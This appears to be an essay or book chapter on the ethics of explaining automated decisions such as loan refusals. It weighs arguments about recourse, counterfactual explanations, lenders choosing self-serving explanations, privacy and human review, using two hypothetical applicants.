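Recourse requires more than reversing one refusal. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano compare it to friendship, drawing on the philosopher Philip Pettit. A friend favours you now and would still do so if things went wrong, and someone with recourse can likewise expect to recover from future refusals. The two also argue, for readers who put dignity ahead of consequences, that dignity rests on being able to choose goals and direct one's own life.

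A decision against someone can also harm other parts of their life. In a New Jersey study of people whose driving licences had been suspended, 42% said they had lost their jobs, and 45% of those couldn't find another.

The argument supports sending Ana a letter that gives a target and the date until which it holds. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano would add a sentence telling her to appeal if she already meets the target, since an appeal could reveal an error in her file.

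Rejection letters from different institutions can give conflicting advice. In one example, an academic is turned down for every job. Research universities advise publishing more, while small teaching colleges advise teaching instead of publishing more. Each piece of advice may be sound, but the academic can't follow both.

The argument entitles Ben to less. If he wants to borrow $20,000 on a pension of $9,000, the refusal may be right, and nobody owes him a reversal. Step 2 requires only that he can recover from the setback somehow, perhaps through another lender. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) point out in *Explanation Hacking* that knowing which possibilities are closed also helps people plan. On that view, Ben is owed a clear statement that this lender won't approve him, so that he stops trying to qualify.

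Some critics may call recourse a distraction that gives poor people more paperwork when they need more security. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano reply that society can work on both, and that the privileged already have recourse. A rich person, for example, can pay a lawyer to get a parking ticket cancelled. This is a good reason to spread recourse more evenly, though a better letter would not raise Ben's pension.

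### Speaking up for oneself

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, asks what a person needs in order to deal with a powerful institution. She takes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon the idea that rights limit what decision-makers may do, and argues that a right to an explanation meets three conditions:

- It protects a weighty interest that many people share and that is under threat. The interest is "informed self-advocacy", which means having a say in the rules, following them to reach one's goals, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness.
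- Nothing else protects that interest as well.
- It costs nobody more than they could reasonably be asked to bear.

The right applies to institutions that people can't realistically avoid, because these coerce people or control things that everyone needs.

To support the second condition, Vredenburgh describes Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs he was qualified for. All the applications included personality tests, and he got none of the jobs. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most people in Behm's position don't have a lawyer for a father. They might learn their score without knowing what the test was supposed to measure or whether it did so well.

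Vredenburgh thinks people are owed the rule and the reasons for it, rather than a counterfactual, along with a general account of what leads to the result the rule rewards, such as repaying loans. In this view, institutions can simplify the description of the rule to keep costs down, and experts should help people use it for free, as caseworkers do in welfare offices. When Indiana automated its welfare decisions, people received notices saying "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to call to find out which document was missing.

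Ana would learn from this that card use counts because people close to their limits miss more payments, but not that 60% is enough. Vredenburgh rejects detailed personal advice as too expensive, but a lender can calculate a target for Ana in a fraction of a second. Most of the expense is in finding out what she can do, and the free expert could ask her that.

Vredenburgh's proposal helps Ben more than any counterfactual would. If the lender writes that it counts years in a job because they show steady income, Ben can answer that his pension is steadier than most wages. He can make that case to the lender, a regulator or a newspaper, even though he can't change any single feature enough to qualify.

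### Being properly considered

A decision may already have wronged someone by the time it is explained. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Behrends, Basl and Grant argue that decision-makers owe people duties of consideration, some about what the decision-makers know and some about how they act. Using an automated system sometimes violates these duties, which is a strong reason not to use opaque systems.

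On one reading, a lender must find out what matters about an applicant and then give it proper weight. If nobody at the lender knows how its model treats card use, nobody there can say whether Ana's card use was given proper weight. A search program could still produce a valid counterfactual for her, because it needs only the model's outputs. She would then know how to get the loan but would still have grounds to complain about how the lender treated her.

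If there is such a duty, it should also cover simple models. Ben's lender adds three numbers, and its staff know exactly how, but the lender has not thought about pensioners. Its rule gives a man with a secure pension the same zero for employment as someone with no prospect of any income.

A bank with a million applicants can't have somebody think about each one. It can, however, consider types of people when it designs the model, and let individuals raise whatever it missed. Interpreting the duty this way makes it practical, and makes human review more important than the explanation letter.

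### The case against a right to an explanation

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases no such right exists. They consider several meanings of the phrase, including a right to an explanation of one decision or of a whole system. They say that the most plausible versions of the right are unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what people want from them.

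Ana's situation partly supports them. If her file contains an error, the best remedy is to show her the file and let her correct it. If she wants the loan, she needs a target, which is advice. If the lender discriminates, an audit of thousands of decisions will show it far more reliably than her letter. And if its model combines thousands of features, there may be no explanation that is both true and short enough to follow.

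Karlan and Kugelberg accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right.

That last step is the weakest, because rights often guard against rare events. Few people are wrongly imprisoned, but everyone should be able to challenge their detention. The case for a right depends on how serious the rare event is and how much it costs to protect everyone. American lenders have given reasons for their decisions for decades, so they can clearly bear the cost in consumer credit. A company that would have to replace its whole system to produce an explanation has a much better argument against having to provide one.

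Ben's case also doesn't fit their alternatives well. An audit could find, without any effort from Ben, that he has no recourse, which is an advantage over a right that he has to use. But somebody must then judge whether the rule that excludes him is defensible. That requires the lender's reasons, and Ben may notice a flaw in them that an auditor misses.

### Letting the lender choose the explanation

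Even people who think explanations are owed may doubt that counterfactuals are the right kind. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh compare counterfactuals to "p-hacking", in which researchers keep adjusting an analysis until a result looks statistically significant. A complicated model may allow thousands of true counterfactuals for one refusal, so a company can search for one that suits it.

In their example, a bank refuses a 65-year-old mainly because of age. Two counterfactuals are true:

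- If you had been five to ten years younger, you would have received the loan.
- If you had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 more a year, you would have received the loan.

The applicant can act only on the sentence about debt and income, so a program that looks for recourse would choose it. The bank would prefer it too, because the sentence about age might lead to a complaint. Barocas and colleagues also warned about advice that hides a reason for refusal the applicant cannot change.

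Sullivan and Kasirzadeh add that practical advice shifts the blame onto the person who receives it. They imagine a landlord who breaks the fire regulations, which lets a fire spread through a block of flats. When the tenants ask why it spread, the landlord says it would not have done so if they had kept fewer books and installed fountains along their walls. This is true, and the tenants could do it next time, but it is an outrageous answer. The comparison fits the bank that counted age against an applicant, but it fits Ana's lender less well, since a lender does nothing wrong by noticing that she has nearly used up her card limit.

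Their remedy is to put understanding first. The lender must always give the main reason, and may add advice as long as it doesn't present the advice as the explanation. *From Explanation to Recommendation* (Sullivan and Verreault-Julien, 2022) proposes calling such advice a recommendation and judging it by the capability approach, a theory in ethics that looks at what people are really able to do and be. By that standard, "take a job" is a bad recommendation for Ben even though the model would accept the result.

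Finding the main reason isn't always easy. For the 65-year-old, age both counted most and gave the nearest counterfactual. Ana lost the most points for her card use, but the smallest change that would alter her result is a second year in her job. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh admit that their approach leaves some room for choosing a convenient answer, so they want whoever designs the method to register its assumptions in advance and stick to them. Barocas and colleagues similarly say that lenders should, at a minimum, disclose how they generate explanations. This seems the easiest reform to justify, because it reveals nothing about the model's weights and would let an auditor rerun the method to check that the lender followed it.

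The lender may also make money from its choice of explanation. *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* discusses explanations as a place for advertising. Suppose a debt consolidation company pays the lender for each customer it sends. The lender could then earn money if Ana's letter mentions card debt, but not if it tells her to wait a year. Both explanations would be true, and she couldn't tell from the letter why she got one and not the other.

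### Advice that needs to know about a person's life

A lender with good intentions faces a different problem, which Barocas and colleagues call the autonomy paradox. The explanation is meant to give Ana more control over her life. But to choose a useful one, the lender has to either guess what is good for her, which is paternalistic, or find out by learning about her mother, her health and her plans.

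Collecting all this could damage the rest of her life. Barocas and colleagues rely on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, in which information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. If lenders studied people's friendships on social media, people would start choosing or hiding friends for the sake of their credit.

Advice can also imply judgments about how to live. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh mention a suggestion to reduce debt by cutting non-essential spending, which might count a person's church donations as a luxury.

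Letting Ana rule out features without saying why, or choose among several suggestions, avoids some of the intrusion. But a lender worried about secrecy will want to send few suggestions.

Barocas and colleagues also ask why nobody thinks that hiring a lawyer reduces a client's autonomy, although clients give lawyers private information and let them make important decisions. The difference is that lawyers must act in their clients' interests and lenders have no such duty. Barocas and colleagues suggest exploring a similar duty for institutions that explain their decisions.

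A duty to act in Ana's interest would be awkward for a lender, because it could mean telling her that a competitor offers cheaper loans or that she shouldn't borrow at all. It is more natural to give the job to somebody else, such as Vredenburgh's free expert. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano want the system to let representatives, including relatives, act on a person's behalf, for example when a hospital patient is on morphine and the insurer refuses to pay. Ana could tell such a representative about her mother without the lender finding out.

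### When nothing the person can do would help

Ben's lender could respond to his situation in four ways, which it can combine.

When someone has no feasible way to reverse a decision, the simplest thing is to tell them so. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano discuss a would-be pilot with poor eyesight who could qualify only by having risky surgery. Suggesting the surgery implies that he has only himself to blame if he declines it. They would limit how burdensome a suggestion may be. If even the easiest route exceeded that limit, the decision letter would say that a reversal is probably not feasible and describe the route only as information. Counting these letters would also show how many people the system shuts out.

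The lender can fairly object that Ben might have an option it doesn't know about, such as renting out a room. In its letter, the lender should therefore list the changes it considered, say that it found none that would work, and invite him to suggest others, which is still kinder than advising a retired man to get a job.

The lender could also give its reasons, including why each feature counts. Lenders usually object that this would reveal trade secrets or help applicants game the system, and Wachter and colleagues list both concerns among the barriers to explanation. Neither objection is strong here. The lender can say "We count years in a job as a sign of steady income" without disclosing how many points a year is worth. Ben also can't game a rule he has no way to satisfy, though he could pass the letter on to people who can.

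When people can game a feature, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano ask whether the decision should depend on it at all. If software that scores video interviews rewards smiling, applicants will fake smiles, and the fault lies partly with the software. They think manipulation may even be justified against a blatantly unfair system, as when a Black job-seeker changes his name so that employers will take his CV seriously.

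A human reviewer could consider the pension itself. Review costs money, but the lender could reserve it for people with no recourse. Suppose the lender refuses 10,000 people a year, 2,000 of them have no recourse, and each review costs $50, for a total of $100,000. If reviewers approve 200 people and a tenth of them default, the lender earns $600 on each of the 180 who repay and loses $3,000 on each of the other 20, a net gain of $48,000. The reviews then cost it $52,000 overall, or about $5 for every refusal. These figures are invented, and the result depends on reviewers choosing well. Loan officers have biases of their own, which is one reason lenders adopted models.

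The most drastic response is not to use the model. Vredenburgh would rule out opaque systems when the stakes are high, the system distributes harms or things people are entitled to, and people have no chance to understand how to satisfy the rules. When a system distributes other benefits, she would accept more abstract explanations. She treats credit as an entitlement when she explains why American law requires reasons for every refusal.

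Lenders reply that accuracy also helps borrowers, because a less accurate model refuses more people who would have repaid. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) support this argument in *Unpacking the Black Box*, where they study a regulator who can learn only a little about a lender's algorithm. In their economic model, allowing only algorithms simple enough to be fully transparent is inefficient if complex ones perform sufficiently better and the lender's interests aren't too far from the regulator's. A lender that picks explanations for profit may not meet the second condition.

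A ban on opaque models also wouldn't help Ben, because the rule that shuts him out is simple enough to work out on paper. A duty aimed at his problem would require the lender to look for models that exclude fewer people, and to use one if it predicts about as well, as some did in the tests on public credit data. If the model that excludes fewer people is clearly less accurate, the lender has to weigh Ben's interest against those of the borrowers that model would wrongly refuse. If Ben really couldn't repay, excluding him isn't a fault.

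### Stakes and alternatives

All these duties become stronger when people have nowhere else to go. Suppose each of five lenders rejects 20,000 of the same 100,000 applicants. If the rejections are unrelated, only about 32 people are rejected by all five (100,000 × 0.2⁵). If all five lenders buy the same score, that number is 20,000. Real lenders fall somewhere in between, because they look at similar features. Vredenburgh says personal explanations matter less when there is a variety of scoring models, and that when people have few routes to something they need, the better response may be to create more. A lender that understands pensions, for example, would help Ben more than any letter would.

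The stakes are often higher in medicine, but patients sometimes need something other than advice. Jongepier and Keymolen's *Explanation and agency* treats medicine as a leading case and argues that, whether a machine or a human decides, a person is owed an explanation when a choice significantly affects her and she doesn't understand it. A patient waiting for a liver meets this test. She can't move to another waiting list or do anything to raise her score. She needs the rule, including its five-year limit on counted survival, the reason for that limit, and a way to object to it. Sarah Meredith got none of these when she asked the health service to explain the score.

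Rosa is deciding whether to take a statin, and her doctor owes her an honest estimate of what each option would do, including how uncertain that estimate is. Her doctor already has to act in her interest, so she can talk about her family and her habits without the worry that Barocas and colleagues raise about lenders.

Most marketing decisions have low stakes, since a customer who misses a voucher for a coat can buy a different coat. Advertisements for jobs, homes and loans matter more, but a right to request an explanation is almost useless to people who never saw the advertisements. Karlan and Kugelberg are right that other measures, such as regular audits of who sees the offers, work better in these cases.
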